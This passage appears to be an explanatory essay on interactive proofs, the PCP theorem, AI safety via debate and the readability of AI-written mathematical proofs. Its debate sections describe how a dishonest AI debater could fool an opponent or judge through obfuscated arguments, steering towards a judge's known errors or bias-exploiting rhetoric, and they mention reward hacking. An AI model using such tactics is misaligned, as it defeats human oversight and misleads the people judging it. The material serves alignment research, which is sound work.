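Take the formula "(x or y) and (not x or z)". As a polynomial, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, and "not x or z" becomes 1 − x + xz. Their product g is 1 for each assignment of 0s and 1s that makes the formula true and 0 for the others. A prover claims that the values of g over all eight assignments add up to 4:

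| Round | Prover sends | Checker adds the values at 0 and 1 | Checker picks | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + x − x² | 2 + 2 = 4 | x = 10 | −88 |
| 2 | −80 + 72y | −80 − 8 = −88 | y = 3 | 136 |
| 3 | 153 − 170z | 153 − 17 = 136 | z = 7 | −1,037 |

The first polynomial is the sum of g over the four choices of y and z. The checker picks x = 10 at random, and the polynomial's value there, −88, becomes the claim for the second round. After three rounds, the checker directly computes g(10, 3, 7) = −17 × 61 = −1,037 and accepts.

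Suppose the prover had claimed that the sum was 5. The correct polynomial would fail the first test, so the prover might send 2 + 2x − x², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. At x = 10 this gives −78, but the true value is −88, so the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. With arithmetic modulo a prime near a billion, the chance that a random choice lets the prover escape detection in this example is below one in 100 million.

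Adding up the eight values directly would have been easier here, but with 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ values to add, and the checker still needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of g.

Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, states that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those that an algorithm can solve in polynomial memory. The checker needs only polynomial time and random numbers, but an honest prover may need exponential time because it has to add up exponentially many values. A prover that knows the answer through a clever argument may therefore be unable to convince the checker with this kind of proof. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed interactive proofs with a polynomial-time prover for many computations that can run in parallel.

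In 1992, Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues proved the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem. It shows that anyone who has a certificate for a "yes" answer to an NP problem can turn it into a written proof that a checker can test by reading only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. The new proof is at most polynomially longer than the certificate. The checker always accepts a correct proof, and rejects any supposed proof of a false claim at least half the time. Repeating the check thirty times reduces the chance of being fooled to about one in a billion, however long the proof is.

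Spot checks don't work on ordinary proofs, because a supposed proof of a false statement may have only one bad line among ten million. The PCP theorem shows how to rewrite proofs with so much redundancy that any supposed proof of a false statement must have errors in a sizeable fraction of the places a checker might look. The prover has to find an ordinary proof first, then rewrite it and commit to the text before the checker chooses where to look. The theorem applies to mathematics because "this statement has a ZFC proof of at most n symbols" is an NP question. But the checker learns only that a proof exists, and still has to make sure that the statement is the intended one.

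### Debate

Sum-check works only if someone can write the question as a formula. If the answer depends partly on what a person would think of a piece of writing, there is no formula to turn into a polynomial. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate, which does not require a formula. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner.

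*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes one step, a call to a library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

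By the 2018 theorem, a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. Any such question reduces to whether the first player can win the variable-setting game from the discussion of the relativization barrier. The debater who answers yes plays first, and the one who answers no plays second. Whoever is right has a winning strategy, and the judge only has to put the final values into the formula to see who won.

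*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for every question debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to inspect only about log n bits of the debate, where n is the length of the question. If a circuit with a billion gates can compute the answer, about 33 bits are enough. The paper also shows that finding a problem in P that needs at least log n + 6 bits would prove that the problem has no circuit with fewer than about 8n gates, which would be a new circuit lower bound.

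### Flaws that neither debater can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises because real AI systems don't play perfectly. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 400-digit number N is prime, when it is the product of two secret 200-digit primes. The debater divides the possible factors up to √N into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor of N. The opponent can use a fast test to find out that N is not prime, so one of the 1,000 claims must be false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, so the opponent has to guess which claim to dispute. If every range is equally likely to contain the factor, the opponent chooses the wrong one 999 times in 1,000 and loses. According to a 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the problem appeared unplanned in experiments.

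Doubly-efficient debate (2024) avoids the problem by requiring a debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent points to a bad step, and the judge checks it. An honest debater can then win with a reasonable amount of computing, but the full argument must be short enough to write out. For the large program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

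Prover–estimator debate lets debaters split up claims again, but changes who chooses the next claim to debate. The prover divides a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99.9% probability of containing no factor. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is, it cannot improve on those odds, so it loses.

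Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees:

- An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using not much more computing than the prover does.
- An honest prover can win against any estimator, provided that it can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly.

The argument about 1,000 ranges is unstable even if N is prime, because lowering each probability from 100% to 99.9% could reverse the conclusion. The protocol would reject it, and an honest prover would need a different argument, such as a short proof that N is prime. Rejecting unstable arguments is cautious, but it prevents the method from confirming a truth whose only efficient arguments are unstable.

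### When the judge is wrong or unsure

The theory represents human judgement as an oracle. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for instance, models it as a function that returns 0 or 1 for every question. This suits questions with definite answers, such as which version of a library is installed. It is less suited to a question like "Would this city be better off with a new airport?", because the judge might remain undecided even if the debaters agree about every fact, or might answer differently depending on which debater spoke last. For such questions, the theorems guarantee at most that the winning answer matches the oracle's output, and there may be no single consistent oracle.

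A judge who is usually right may not be good enough either. If the judge answers 990 out of 1,000 small questions correctly, and a debate ends with one small question, a dishonest debater who knows the judge's weaknesses will try to steer towards one of the ten that the judge gets wrong. The stability condition helps against small errors in many claims, since it excludes conclusions that depend on getting them all exactly right, but it does not help if the judge is confidently wrong about something important.

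Experiments on debate have given mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single expert argue for one answer brought no such improvement. Weighted voting among several human judges reached 65.3%. Weaker language models mostly showed no comparable gain from debate, and some became less accurate. The result for AI judges matters because most earlier experiments used them, as would any training process too large for people to supervise.

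Other researchers are more optimistic about AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a strong model on rewards from a fixed, weaker one and found that debate training reduced reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also supports the method. By contrast, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studied debates in which one side deliberately used rhetoric that exploits human biases. It kept only the debates in which the rhetoric had already swayed an AI judge, so its results don't show how often such tactics would work in ordinary debates.

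### Who understands the new proofs?

On 7 October, the day after OpenAI's large release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Dana Moshkovitz found the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture impossible to read without AI help. When she asked GPT-6 Astra what one important component was for, it had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer.

In *Mathematics and AI*, Goldberg (2026) compares a Lean proof to directions that specify every footstep, which would get you to your destination without teaching you the route. Goldberg also thinks the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture teaches us almost nothing, although it is only a few lines long and anyone can check it.

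AI systems' proofs are hard to follow partly because of how they are organised. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with mathlib, which people built. A proof can be shortened by stating each repeated piece once, as a lemma. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving, and mathlib's achieved 73%. Removing intermediate claims would shorten 40% of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13% of mathlib's. The comparison is a little unfair, because mathlib's contributors edit proofs for reuse, but it suggests that many of the AI systems' lemmas do little to organise the argument.

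People can rewrite an AI's proof for human readers afterwards. In May, five mathematicians published a shorter, readable version of OpenAI's unit distance proof on the day it was announced. Others soon simplified the proof about Landau–Siegel zeros. *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026) is a human-readable account, written without AI, of Lean proofs from the system AxiomProver. The paper notes that producing such an account is difficult because Lean code is written for a type-checker. A few people can do this for a famous theorem, but OpenAI's October release alone had 722 papers.

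### Why alignment research may need explanations

For some purposes, a certificate is enough. If Lean verifies a proof that a program is memory-safe, and the definition of memory safety is right, engineers can use the program without understanding the proof. After each change to the program, they can ask the prover for a new proof.

Alignment researchers more often have to work out what to prove. The mathematician David Bessis describes a similar experience in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). One of his best theorems was easy to prove once he had the right definitions, and the hard part was finding a framework in which he could state it. The stability condition in prover–estimator debate is an example from alignment. The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem, and a revision dated July 2026 uses the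 overall probability of each claim instead. Lean would have rejected the faulty proof, but it could not have checked whether the new condition is a reasonable requirement for human arguments. To judge that, researchers need to understand what the condition does in the proof.

Explanations from an AI system can mislead, and a reader who cannot follow the proof may be easy to persuade. Mathematicians can test their understanding of an idea by using it to prove something else. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, Francesco Fournier-Facio used the criterion behind OpenAI's non-sofic group to construct a different kind of example, and Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom derived further examples from the same mechanism. Alignment researchers could similarly test an explanation of a neural network by using it to predict how a particular change will affect the network's behavior, and then making the change.
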